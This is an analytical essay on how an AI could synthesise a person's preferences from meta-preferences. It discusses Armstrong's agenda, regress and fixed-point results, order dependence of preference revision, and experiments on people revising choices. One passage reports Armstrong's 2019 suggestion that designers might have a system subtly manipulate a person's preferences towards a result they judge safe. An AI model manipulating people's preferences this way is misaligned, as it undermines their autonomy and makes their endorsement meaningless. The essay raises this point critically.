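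In the agenda, even the use of reason depends on meta-preferences. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong treats rationality as one way of resolving conflicts between preferences, which a person may or may not want the procedure to use. People don't always change their minds when they can't find the flaw in an argument, and he thinks we would not want them to. If someone has never considered how to combine her preferences, the procedure uses a default method. A commenter on *A theory of human values* argues that any such scheme must eventually defer to a framework or reflection procedure that someone specified in advance. Armstrong's defence is that he does this openly and lets strong meta-preferences override many of the defaults.

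### Preferences that apply to themselves

The ordering excludes any meta-preference that refers to itself, and any group that refer to one another in a circle. This rules out many ordinary opinions. "Favour simple preferences" is itself a simple preference, so it applies to itself. Suppose it has weight 2 and, in each round, increases the weight of every simple preference by a percentage equal to ten times its own current weight. Its weight goes from 2 to 2.4 in the first round, then to about 2.98 and 3.86, and passes 37 in the seventh. It eventually outweighs any complicated preference the person has, even though her taste for simplicity has not become any stronger.

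"Penalise simple preferences" is itself a simple preference, so it penalises itself. Suppose it has weight 2 and removes all weight from simple preferences whenever it is in force. In the first round it removes its own weight. It is then no longer in force, so its original weight returns and the cycle repeats. A milder version can settle. If each round changes its weight from w to 2/(1 + w), the weight goes from 2 to 0.67, 1.2, 0.91 and 1.05, and approaches 1. Whether the weight cycles or settles at half its original value depends on how the designer translates "penalise" into arithmetic.

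Armstrong says he would let meta-preferences govern much more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reached a result and did not artificially boost some preferences through feedback. The milder penalty meets both conditions in this one case, while the growing taste for simplicity meets neither. If the designer capped all weights at 10, this taste would settle at the cap and so meet the first condition, but its strength would still come from feedback.

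The earlier post contains a candidate method. It sets any value's endorsement of itself to zero, then orders the values and lets each adjust only the later ones, with no weight allowed to fall below zero. It averages the results over every possible order. Suppose one value has weight 3, another has weight 2, and each subtracts its own adjusted weight from the other. If the stronger goes first, it keeps 3 and reduces the weaker to 0. If the weaker goes first, it keeps 2 and reduces the stronger to 1. The average weight is 2 for the stronger value and 1 for the weaker.

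Averaging over all orders always gives a result when there are finitely many values, although ten values already have 3,628,800 orders. It handles feedback less well. Suppose a person has two similar values of weight 2, one for simple principles and one for elegant principles, and each adds its adjusted weight to the other. Whichever comes first stays at 2 and raises the second to 4, so each averages 3 across the two orders, for a total weight of 6. If the learner had recorded them as a single value of weight 4, it would have stayed at 4 because a value cannot endorse itself. The outcome therefore depends on how the learner divides up what the person said.

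Another kind of preference concerns the result as a whole. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and Armstrong has the impression that some of them would strongly prefer a pure version of their theory to a mixture that is 99.99 per cent pure. Adjusting a single weight cannot capture this preference. His agenda accepts "simple preferences should get extra weight", which concerns how the individual preferences are weighted, but excludes "the result should be simple". *Synthesising divergent preferences* takes a milder approach and weighs a wish for simple models alongside a person's utilitarian and egalitarian convictions. This is workable, but it overrules someone who cares above all about purity.

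The hardest preference to satisfy is "reject any values computed for me". A person with this preference wants a different utility function from whichever one the system produces, so no result can satisfy her. Armstrong considers it very common, since people dislike being told what they want. In the earlier post he suggests that if someone would object equally to every result, the system may as well ignore the objection, but if she would object more to some results than to others, the system can treat the objection as a penalty and try to reduce it.

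That advice addresses the arithmetic but not the reason for the objection, which is that someone else did the computing. Armstrong recognised this in 2019 and suggested letting the person help construct the result. He also suggested that, if designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. This would produce self-endorsement, in the sense that she would approve of the process, but her approval would not be evidence that the process had been right about her.

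### Why Armstrong does not aim at equilibrium

Armstrong states that his result is not a reflective equilibrium. A person with strong meta-preferences for consistency will get a more consistent utility function, and a bigot will get a bigoted one. The procedure removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes but is not otherwise meant to improve anyone.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong argues that aiming at equilibrium puts people under pressure to discard what they care about, because equilibrium is easy to reach with very simple preferences, or with completely flat ones that rank nothing above anything else. He thinks the risk of losing valuable preferences is much greater than any gain in elegance. He also thinks that if many people with very different preferences reached similar equilibria, this would be a sign that the process had thrown away most of what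 made them different. Philosophers might instead take it as a sign that these people had found something true, which is a common argument for reflection.

The first reason is sound but limited, because advocates of reflective equilibrium require more than stability. A person must also account for her considered judgments, and flat preferences would not do that. The second reason depends on which differences are worth keeping. Suppose two people disagree about felling a forest only because one of them believes that trees can think. Armstrong's own procedure would correct the belief so that they agreed, and he would not regret the lost difference. Convergence destroys something valuable only if the differences it removes were not mistakes, and the fact that people converged does not show whether they were.

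He also keeps one check outside the hierarchy. He wants to be able to ask whether the finished utility function would be a disaster, using considerations that are hard to express as a list of weighted preferences. This is prudent, but it means that the procedure alone does not settle what the person values, because someone must still decide what counts as a disaster.

### Levels without end

People can usually ask whether they endorse their highest meta-preference, and that question adds another level. If the levels never end, a pass from top to bottom has nowhere to start. One can still cut the hierarchy off after two levels, then three, and so on, and check whether the results approach a limit.

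Suppose that every level from the third upwards halves the effect of the one below. The man's generosity has weight 4.5 with two levels and 3.75 with three. A fourth level weakens the third and brings the weight back up to 4.125, a fifth gives about 3.94, and a sixth gives about 4.03. The weight converges to 4, which is also the weight of comfort, but his decision never settles. With an even number of levels, generosity weighs more than comfort and he gives the money away. With an odd number, it weighs less and he keeps it. If each level cancelled the one below instead of halving its effect, the weight itself would alternate between 4.5 and 3.

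*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) studies a similar regress. A person can take either $100 or the value of a formula, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The value is fixed, but she may not know it. She can choose at once or try to calculate it first. If she is unsure which method of calculation is best, she could consult a book of methods, but she might then be unsure which book to buy. If she chooses actions imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, it seems odd to assume that she chooses perfectly among ways of thinking.

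Lipman asks whether a list of an agent's options can be complete, meaning that it includes every way she has of resolving her uncertainty about the options on it. Such a list is a fixed point, because expanding it would add nothing. He builds the list in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, level 1 adds procedures that investigate the actions before choosing one, level 2 adds procedures that also investigate the level 1 procedures, and so on.

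All the finite levels together are generally not enough. A procedure might first ask a question about level 0, then one that arises only at level 1, then one that arises only at level 2, and so on. It belongs to no finite level, because it always goes on to a question from a higher one. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, using set theory to define a first level after all of them, another after that, and so on through ever larger infinities. Eventually there is a level so high that no procedure can ask enough questions to work its way up to it, even counting those it would ask under every possible set of answers. Every procedure available at that level already appears at a lower one, so the list of procedures stops growing.

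The proof needs only two main conditions. The first is that each question may depend on only a limited number of the separate aspects of her uncertainty, although the limit can be infinite. If every possible question were allowed, there would be no fixed point, because a set of possibilities always has more yes-or-no questions about it than members (three possibilities allow eight questions). The second is consistency, which means that adding a new level must not change how she values any earlier option. The finite levels are enough if, in addition, each question has finitely many possible answers and concerns finitely many aspects of her uncertainty, and each procedure has a limit on its number of steps. Those restrictions suit a person who has to decide by a deadline.

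Lipman's result is only partly reassuring. It proves that a complete list exists but gives no method for writing it down. The economist modeling the person carries out the infinite construction, which the person never thinks through herself. She picks the option that looks best to her, and she may be badly wrong. No procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some doubt always remains. The model also takes her first impressions as given, and Lipman expects them to vary with how the problem is presented.

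The consistency condition is the main obstacle to applying the result to meta-preferences. The condition is natural in his setting, because learning that a book of methods exists does not change how much she would like $100. But a meta-preference is meant to change the value of something below it. Each new level changed the weight of the man's generosity, so his hierarchy violates the condition from the second level onwards. If each level cancels the one below, the finite levels do not even settle on a definite weight to carry beyond them.

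A defender could treat ways of reflecting as options. The man would then keep his present preferences and use them to choose between acting now, acting after one round of reflection, and acting after a round of thought about how to reflect. The condition could hold for such a list, and a complete list could exist. But this would be a fixed point in his options for reflecting, and would not show that his preferences settle.

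Philip Trammell's "Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty" concerns a related regress. A person may be unsure what she ought to do, unsure which theory should guide her when she is unsure, and unsure how to choose between those theories. The man's position seems more like this regress than like a difficult calculation, because each new level can change the verdict reached at the level below.

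Averaging is one simple way for such a regress to settle. Suppose the man has two views about how much weight generosity deserves, 3 and 4.5. At the next level he is unsure how far to trust each view, so he moves each a quarter of the way towards the other, to 3.375 and 4.125. If he does the same at every level, the gap halves each time and both views approach 3.75. He can calculate this limit without working through the levels or reaching a final one.

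This works only if the numbers mean the same thing on both views. If one view only ranks actions and the other scores them, there is nothing to average. The same problem arises if one view treats a duty as absolute. A person must also remain willing to make concessions at every level. If the two views move towards each other by a quarter of the gap, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, they never meet. One settles at about 3.53 and the other at about 3.97. Both are below 4, so the man would keep his bonus on either view, even though the disagreement about his generosity would never end.

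## How the order of revision changes the result

Someone who arranges her meta-preferences in levels has decided in advance which to act on first. Most people hold several views about how they ought to change, in no set order, and act on whichever comes to mind. Even two simple views can lead the same person to opposite conclusions, depending on which she acts on first.

### Two rules and no agreed order

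Suppose the official gives tradition a weight of 5 and freedom a weight of 4, written (5, 4). She dislikes being torn, so when two of her values conflict she wants to give up the weaker one. Rule C, for consistency, does this by setting the smaller weight to zero. She also suspects that her upbringing taught her to undervalue freedom, and she thinks that anyone who cares about freedom at all should care about it a great deal. Rule P, for promotion, therefore raises the weight of freedom to 6 if it has any weight, and otherwise does nothing.

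If she applies C first, freedom is the weaker value and drops to zero, which leaves her at (5, 0). P no longer applies, because she no longer cares about freedom at all, and C has nothing left to remove. If she applies P first, she moves to (5, 6). Tradition is now the weaker value, so C removes it and she ends at (0, 6), where again neither rule changes anything. She supports the school law at (5, 0) and opposes it at (0, 6).

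She might try to avoid the problem by applying both rules at once. From (5, 4), C would lower freedom by 4 and P would raise it by 2. If she adds the two changes, freedom drops by 2 and her weights become (5, 2). From there, C would lower freedom by 2 and P would raise it by 4, so she returns to (5, 4). Freedom alternates between 4 and 2 for as long as she continues. Tradition always outweighs freedom, so she supports the law in every round even though her weights never settle.

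She could also average the weights that the two rules give. C gives freedom a weight of 0 and P gives it 6, so she moves to (5, 3) and stays there, because the rules give the same weights in the next round. This keeps both values, but either rule alone would still change her weights. It also leaves her permanently torn, which C was meant to resolve.

Armstrong's earlier method averages the results over every possible order. The two orders end at (5, 0) and (0, 6), which average to (2.5, 3). Freedom is now slightly ahead, so she opposes the law, whereas she supports it if she averages in each round.

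Her preferences and her two views about revising them are the same in all these cases. Only the method of combining the views differs, and neither view determines which method to use. The choice is therefore a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. If she thinks averaging is fairest, that opinion is another meta-preference, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

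### Confluence and Newman's lemma

When a program simplifies a formula by applying rules in no fixed order, computer scientists likewise need to know whether the order can affect the answer. Ivanov's *On Newman's Lemma and Non-termination* gives the standard definitions. An abstract rewriting system is a set of states and a relation that specifies which states can follow which in one step. For the official, a state is a pair of weights, and a step is an application of C or P that changes at least one weight.

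A normal form of a state is a state that she can reach from it and where no further step is possible. Both (5, 0) and (0, 6) are normal forms of (5, 4). A system is terminating if it allows no infinite sequence of steps. It is confluent if any two states reachable from the same state can both reach a common state. In a confluent system, a state has at most one normal form, because two different normal forms would have to reach a common state, and no step is possible from either.

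Testing for confluence directly would mean comparing routes of every length. Local confluence is easier to check because it concerns only pairs of single steps. It requires that whenever one state can lead in a single step to two others, some further steps can bring those two to a common state. Newman's lemma, which M. H. A. Newman published in 1942, states that a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent. In such a system, every starting point leads to exactly one final state, whatever order the steps come in.

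The official's two rules terminate, since at most two steps from (5, 4) can change anything, but they are not locally confluent. From (5, 4) she can go to (5, 0) or (5, 6). No step leads out of (5, 0), and the only step from (5, 6) leads to (0, 6), so no state can be reached from both.

The order matters to her because P applies only when freedom already has some weight. Suppose P raised freedom to 6 even from zero. If she applied C first, she would go from (5, 0) to (5, 6) and then to (0, 6), which is also where she ends if she applies P first, so the order would no longer matter. But this change would not give a stable result for a colleague who gives tradition a weight of 7. C takes his freedom to 0, P raises it back to 6, and C removes it again because 6 is still less than 7. He keeps alternating between (7, 0) and (7, 6), even though both orders can always bring him to the same weights.

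Newman's lemma requires termination, and a standard counterexample without it resembles ordinary indecision. A woman is torn between a religious life and a secular one. Whichever way she leans, she can either commit to that life for good or switch to leaning the other way. Suppose she leans towards religion. If she switches, she can still switch back and commit to religion later, so both of her possible next steps can lead to the same outcome. The same holds when she leans towards secular life, so the system is locally confluent. Yet she could end up committed to either life. The lemma does not apply because she could also waver for ever. She would be wrong to conclude that her route makes no difference just because her next steps always leave a common outcome possible.

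### When the order cannot matter

Two revisions commute if applying them in either order always gives the same result. Adding 1 to a weight and adding 2 to it commute, and so do doubling it and tripling it. Doubling a weight and adding 1 to it do not commute, because a weight of 4 becomes 9 if the person doubles first and 10 if she adds first. Revisions also commute if they change different weights and neither depends on the weight the other changes. If every pair of revisions commutes, applying each one the same number of times gives the same result in any order.

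The order of revision also makes no difference to a ranking when each revision is a refinement, meaning that it keeps all the old comparisons and all the new ones, and adds only what follows from them. *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision* (Chomicki and Song, 2005) studies people who revise their preferences while searching a database. In one example, a buyer is choosing between a 2002 Volkswagen, a 1997 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. She prefers newer cars of the same make, which eliminates the 1997 Volkswagen. She then adds that she prefers a Volkswagen to any other make of the same year. This eliminates the Kia, because she prefers the 1997 Volkswagen to the Kia and the 2002 Volkswagen to the 1997 one. If she had stated these preferences in the opposite order, the Kia would have been eliminated first and the 1997 Volkswagen second, leaving the same car.

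Refinements behave this way because they only pool comparisons and infer what follows from them. The order of pooling makes no difference, but the pooled comparisons must not form a circle. Chomicki and Song call two sets of preferences compatible if they don't rank any pair of options in opposite ways. Compatible sets can still form a circle when combined. Suppose a person who prefers a to b and c to d adds that she prefers b to c and d to a. The two sets are compatible, but together they put a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a.

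A new preference usually contradicts something the person already thinks. Chomicki and Song handle this with overriding revision, in which the new preference takes precedence. Someone who ranks a over b over c and then comes to prefer b to a ends with b over a over c. If two such changes contradict each other, the later one prevails, so their order matters. Chomicki and Song examine repeated revision only for revisions that preserve every earlier preference, and they leave the connection with repeated changes of belief to later work.

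In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) look more closely at what a person should give up when a new preference conflicts with old ones. AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published a theory of belief change in 1985. Its main idea is that someone who accepts new information should give up as little of her old view as possible. Suppose she ranks 1 over 2 over 3 and then accepts that 3 is better than 1. She cannot keep both 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, because the ranking would run in a circle. If she keeps 1 over 2, her new order is 3, 1, 2. If she keeps 2 over 3, it is 2, 3, 1. She could also give up both and hold only that 3 is better than 1.

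Haret and Wallner's method needs a ranking of the comparisons. The person starts with the new preference and every old comparison it leaves unchallenged. She then restores the others in order of importance, skipping any that would create a cycle. Haret and Wallner prove that every method satisfying their four conditions works as if it followed such a ranking. Principled revision therefore requires something very like a meta-preference, which their theory doesn't supply. One method they describe treats all comparisons as equally important and gives up both challenged comparisons in this example. Another favours comparisons near the top of the list and returns 3, 1, 2. Both methods satisfy the basic conditions, and Haret and Wallner say they want to make such choices coherent without prescribing which is right.

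Two of the conditions concern order. They require that if the person can revise by one new preference and then simply add a second, the result is the same as revising by both together. Haret and Wallner prove that she can rely on these conditions only when the two new preferences are coordinated, which roughly means that the second does not block any combination of old comparisons that the first would have let her keep.

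If the official's preferences are uncoordinated and she applies the method twice, the result can depend on which revision she makes first. Suppose she ranks four uses of a grant in the order dictionary, festival, library, youth club. She is surest that the dictionary should come before the festival, less sure that the festival should come before the library, and least sure that the library should come before the youth club. She then accepts two arguments, one that the youth club is better than the dictionary and one that the library is better than the dictionary.

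If she hears about the youth club first, she gives up the comparison she is least sure of, and her order becomes youth club, dictionary, festival, library. The argument about the library then changes it to youth club, library, dictionary, festival. If she hears about the library first, her order becomes library, dictionary, festival, youth club, and the argument about the youth club then changes it to library, youth club, dictionary, festival. She accepts the same two arguments either way, but the one she hears first determines whether she gives the grant to the youth club or the library. Haret and Wallner do not apply their method repeatedly, and their theory does not determine how the importance of her comparisons carries over from one round to the next, so the example assumes that she remains surest about the dictionary and the festival.

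A stronger guarantee is available when all reflection pushes in the same direction. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) describes a household that can spend its spare income on a newer car or on charity. The car is better for the household now, and charity is better on a second scale. Ertemel calls this scale the Hereafter, after one possible application in Islamic economics. The household chooses, deliberates with more emphasis on the second scale, and chooses again. This process repeats, and the emphasis never decreases. If deliberation changes the household's choice between two options, it must switch to the one that is better on the second scale.

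Ertemel proves that the household can never return to an option it has abandoned. The proof also requires that the household's choices are consistent at each stage, and that it does not start out choosing an option when another is at least as good on both scales and better on at least one. Each switch then leads to an option that is better on the emphasised scale and worse on the other, so no series of switches can lead back to an earlier option. With five options, the household can switch at most four times.

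This guarantees that the household's choice settles, but not that it would settle on the same option after a different series of deliberations. Ertemel's conditions permit a switch but never require one, so the household may keep the car however much it thinks about charity. Each stage in the model is "path independent" in the sense that the household can split a menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners without changing the result. This property concerns how options are grouped at one time, not the order of revisions. The model also holds the facts and the two scales fixed. The official's rule C would not satisfy the model's conditions, because C favours whichever value is already ahead and so can push her in either direction.

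### The same experiences in a different order

Few of these safe cases resemble a person's actual reflection. Some philosophers hold that what a person values is whatever she would want after an idealisation procedure, a specified way of improving her information and reasoning. Many of them accept that the result might depend on the order in which she learned things. She could read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order and end up with different values.

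Order matters because an experience can change how a person takes in the next one. Suppose the official gives culture and freedom a weight of 0.5 each, and reads two memoirs. One, by a man whose school punished him for speaking his language, would lower the weight on freedom by 0.2. The other, by a woman who escaped a village that would not let her study, would raise it by 0.2. A book has only half its usual effect on the official if it goes against the way she already leans. If she reads the man's book first, freedom drops to 0.3 and then rises only to 0.4, so she supports the law. If she reads the woman's first, freedom rises to 0.7 and then drops only to 0.6, so she opposes it. Rereading widens the gap. After she reads both again, in either order, freedom is at 0.3 on the first route and 0.7 on the second.

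In ordinary life the effect could be larger, because what a person reads first also influences whom she meets and what she looks for next. But this argument is only about what could happen, and includes no estimate of how often two orders would lead a careful person to different values, or how far apart those values would be.

The most common reply is that full information would make the order irrelevant. This is largely right for questions of fact, because a reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight reaches the same belief in any order. Suppose the official wants to know whether a language will die out within two generations, and starts with even odds. A census triples the odds that it will, and a report on school enrolment then halves them, leaving odds of 3 to 2. She would reach the same odds if she read the report first, because she would multiply the same numbers.

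A defender could add that the official should not have discounted the memoir that did not appeal to her. An ideal reader would have given both books their full effect, and the weight she gave freedom would have returned to 0.5 in either order. This would settle the matter if the memoirs were evidence about some further fact. But she was reading them to decide what to care about, and there may be no separate fact that determines how much each should move her. Under reflective equilibrium, she is also supposed to judge new claims partly by how well they fit the convictions she already holds. The defender has to explain when that is good reasoning and when it is bias, without assuming which value deserves more weight.

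More information also would not change the official's position once she has applied C and P. At (5, 0) she could know everything about languages, schools and her own psychology, and even that she would have reached (0, 6) by applying P first, but neither rule would move her. If no fact determines which of two ultimate values a person should give up, she cannot find out by learning all the facts.

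Asking what the official would want if she had all the information, without specifying how she acquired it, does not avoid the problem of order. No human mind could hold that much, so the question is about a very different being. Several such beings might know the same facts, resemble the official equally closely, and value different things. A method of reflection that is insensitive to order does not solve the problem either, because she has to choose the method before it can help her, and she might have chosen another if she had done her earlier reading in a different order.

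### Values that do not come back

Armstrong gave a different reason for order dependence in 2015, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. He begins with the test for reflective equilibrium, which is only whether the person still has any urge to revise her morality. The process starts from her original values, but the test doesn't involve them. If something goes badly wrong along the way, she can therefore pass the test with terrible values that are stable and that she is satisfied with.

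Armstrong then considers errors, which any real process contains because people miscalculate, misunderstand ideas and get tired. Once the process reaches a stable state it stays there, so random errors are more likely to end it early than to prolong it. His example is someone who has to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and at any point she could make her task much easier by dropping one, which she is then unlikely to take up again. He calls this premature convergence. An early error also does more damage than a late one, because she makes every later adjustment without the missing value.

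The argument depends on how rarely dropped values return. Suppose that in each round the official has a 1 per cent chance of dropping freedom by mistake. If nothing can restore it, the chance that she still has it is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 300. If she makes mistakes at the same rate but has a 10 per cent chance per round of recovering it, she will have it about 91 per cent of the time in the long run.

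Armstrong offers no measurements, and a commenter on his post disputes that becoming consistent involves losing values. The commenter argues that good reflection redefines an old value so that it still covers the cases where it mattered, and that a person who notices a missing value can go back and correct the mistake. The official might replace "freedom" with "freedom for those old enough to judge", which is better than deleting it. But Armstrong is worried about reflection that goes wrong, including an error that would be hard to notice from the inside, in which someone becomes so enchanted by an imagined future that she overwrites her objections to it.

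Even if the official writes down her original weights and consults them later, she may not recover them. At (5, 0), she can remember that she used to care about freedom without caring about it now, just as a former believer can recite a creed. The same commenter later observes that most Westerners have stopped honouring their ancestors and have let older ideas of personal honour fade, although neither was inconsistent with their other values. He suggests that these values were hard to maintain. Historians have ample records of codes of honour, but the records have not revived them. Although this loss happened across generations rather than within one mind, it shows that knowing about a value does not restore its influence.

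Memory would help only if she also had a meta-preference that treats her former attachments as reasons. Many people have something like this, and will reconsider a commitment because it once meant a great deal to them. The meta-preference cannot require her to restore every former value, or she would also bring back prejudices she was right to abandon. She would do better to record why she gave up each value. "I was tired of feeling torn" is a poor reason, and a later self could recognise that. Even then, she also has to change rule C. If she restores freedom to 4 but keeps C, she will delete freedom again the next time the two values conflict.

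Commenters on Armstrong's post also consider a rule that revision must not make a person's morality less complex, which would prevent her from resolving conflicts by deleting values. One of them objects that a person who has different moral standards for different races would make her morality more consistent, but less complex, by adopting a single standard for everyone, and the rule would forbid that change.

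Armstrong's list of remedies includes staying close to the starting point. Suppose the official may not move any weight more than 3 from its original value. If she applies C first, it lowers freedom only to 1. P then raises freedom to 6, and C lowers tradition to 2, leaving her at (2, 6). If she applies P first, she goes to (5, 6) and then also to (2, 6). The two orders agree because the limit keeps freedom from reaching 0. With a limit of 4, applying C first would reduce freedom to 0 and leave her at (5, 0), while applying P first would lead to (1, 6). Whether order matters therefore depends on the size of the limit, which neither of her rules sets.

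### Comparing several runs

If order can matter and a person may not notice what she has lost, she could repeat the reflection in different orders and compare the results. She might imagine how else it could have gone, or a machine might run the different orders on a model of her. This is the best of the replies because it can reveal order dependence that no single run would show. The official who reaches (5, 0) has no sign that anything is wrong until she sees the run that ended at (0, 6).

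Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Even if ten runs end in the same place, an eleventh might not, unless the process can be proved to terminate and to be locally confluent. The runs may also agree because they share a fault. If nearly every order of revision includes a stage at which the agent is tempted to drop the more demanding value, the agent will drop it in nearly every run, and the runs will agree because of that temptation.

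When runs disagree, counting them does not settle the matter either, because the counts depend on how often each order of revision is tried. Suppose a simulation of the official picks C as her first step 80 per cent of the time, because inner conflict bothers her more often than thoughts about her upbringing do. About 80 per cent of the runs will then end at (5, 0), and she might take this as strong support for the law. But the figure only measures how often inner conflict comes to mind first. If both first steps were equally likely, the runs would split evenly. Someone has to decide which orders to include and how often, and that decision affects the verdict just as the choice between adding and averaging does.

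A person cannot test on herself how the order of reading two memoirs affects her preferences, because she cannot unread them and start again in the other order. Psychologists work around this by asking different groups of people the same questions in different orders.

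## Experiments on people who revise their own preferences

Most experiments on how people revise their preferences use gambles rather than moral questions. Theories of rational choice specify exactly when two choices between gambles conflict, so an experimenter can find a conflict, point it out and record how the person responds. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of studies since 2010 have examined whether people regard such conflicts as mistakes. These studies can show whether people become more consistent, but they can less easily show whether the same people would have reached the same preferences by another route.

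### Arguments for and against a principle

Suppose a person must choose between two gambles on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The safe one pays £10 on tickets 1 to 25. The risky one pays £15 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. Both gambles pay the same amount on the other 75 tickets. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle implies that this amount should not affect her choice. Yet many people take the safe gamble if the 75 tickets pay £10, because they are then certain of £10, and the risky one if those tickets pay nothing. The economist Maurice Allais thought this pattern reasonable. When he put a similar problem to Savage in 1952, Savage violated his own principle, thought it over, changed his choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

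In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Slovic and Tversky asked whether other people would do the same. In their first experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices of this kind, read an argument for choosing the opposite way, and chose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. In the second, people read arguments for both sides before they chose, and also rated the arguments. They found the argument against the principle more compelling, but most of them followed the principle in Allais's problem, a result that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball call puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020).

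Results from 29 people with nothing at stake are weak evidence. Experimenters later repeated the first test with 147 people who could win real money. At first, 87 of them followed the principle and 60 violated it. After reading the case for the principle, 32 of the 60 violators switched to following it. After reading the case for Allais's pattern, 31 of the 87 followers switched to that pattern, and two more began to violate the principle in the opposite direction. The number of violators therefore rose only from 60 to 61, even though 65 people changed sides after reading the arguments.

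The violations also became more consistent in direction. Before the arguments, people violated the principle in each of the two possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators did so in the direction Allais defended. Reflection thus led many participants to one of two positions, each supported by a respectable argument.

This result resembles path dependence, but the experiment did not test for it, because each person's first choice determined which argument she read and the two groups therefore differed from the start. Nobody was asked to choose again without reading an argument, so some of the switching may come from people who were nearly indifferent and would have changed their answers anyway. Pressure to agree with the experimenter is a less likely explanation. Of the people who read the argument for the principle, 53 per cent switched, compared with 36 per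 cent of those who read the argument for Allais's pattern, whereas people who wanted to please should have followed either argument equally often. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments were also about as likely to switch as people who read only the opposing one.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, without trying to persuade them. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first considered a series of rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Wanting one's choices to follow a rule is close to having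 a meta-preference, and here participants could gain or lose money by acting on it.

About 85 per cent of the participants accepted each of the six standard rules. Only about 10 per cent accepted the opposites of these rules, such as one that selects C over A after a person has chosen A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to check that people were not accepting every rule they saw.

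The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not accepted it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. So wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

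Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. In the rest, they did something else, such as changing their choices without removing the conflict. The results varied greatly between rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
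| Make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If A is best of A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same choice after mixing both lotteries with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

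Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit a rule they still accept. By that test, people often treated their violations of the first three rules as mistakes. They left conflicts with the last three rules, which all involve combining probabilities, unresolved much more often. They may have had reasons to, or may not have understood the conflict despite an on-screen explanation. Tiredness may also have contributed, because people left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40 per cent at the last, although this difference could again be due to chance.

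An online version with 500 people, which focused on the rule about mixing, gives more reason for caution. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed the choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. A quarter of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend, and when their choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 22 per cent. Changing a choice to fit a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule reflects what someone really wants. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were also about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the mixing rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

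In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the second rule in the table. They confirm that people want to follow the standard rules. But they find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for the second rule and for transitivity, not for the other four. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a more demanding rule even when someone points it out. In the original study, people changed 79 per cent of the choices that broke the rule of making the same choice each time, but there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule to compare them with.

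The original study also stopped after one round. Nielsen and Rehbeck fixed the list of conflicts before the revisions began, so a participant who removed one conflict and created another never saw the new one. It is not known whether a second look would have led her to confirm her revision, undo it or drop the rule.

### Whether answers to different descriptions come together

Benjamin and colleagues ran an experiment with several rounds, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring convergence. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine choosing between retirement investments that would determine how much money they had to live on each year from age 65. The students saw the investment plans in seven formats. One format showed a plan as a sequence of chances, such as an even chance followed by another even chance. Another gave only the final probabilities, in this case 25 per cent. For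 one pair of plans, 25 per cent of the students chose the first plan when they saw the sequence and 43 per cent when they saw the final probabilities. This is framing dependence, because the plans were the same in both formats.

The software then showed each student pairs of her answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could change either answer, both or neither. It also showed her some pairs that already agreed, to find out whether people change their answers just because someone asks. The 237 students who later returned for a second session changed answers that already agreed in 1.9 per cent of cases, and made conflicting answers agree in 46 per cent. Next, the software pointed out any circles in her choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and offered her the chance to rank the plans. She went through both steps twice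 in each session, for a total of eight rounds over two sessions held two to four weeks apart.

Over the eight rounds, the returning students' conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and their circles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. By the end, a third of the students had no conflicts left. One kind of conflict did not decline. The rate at which students chose differently depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Perhaps some people really care about what they passed up, in which case reflection should not be expected to remove that preference.

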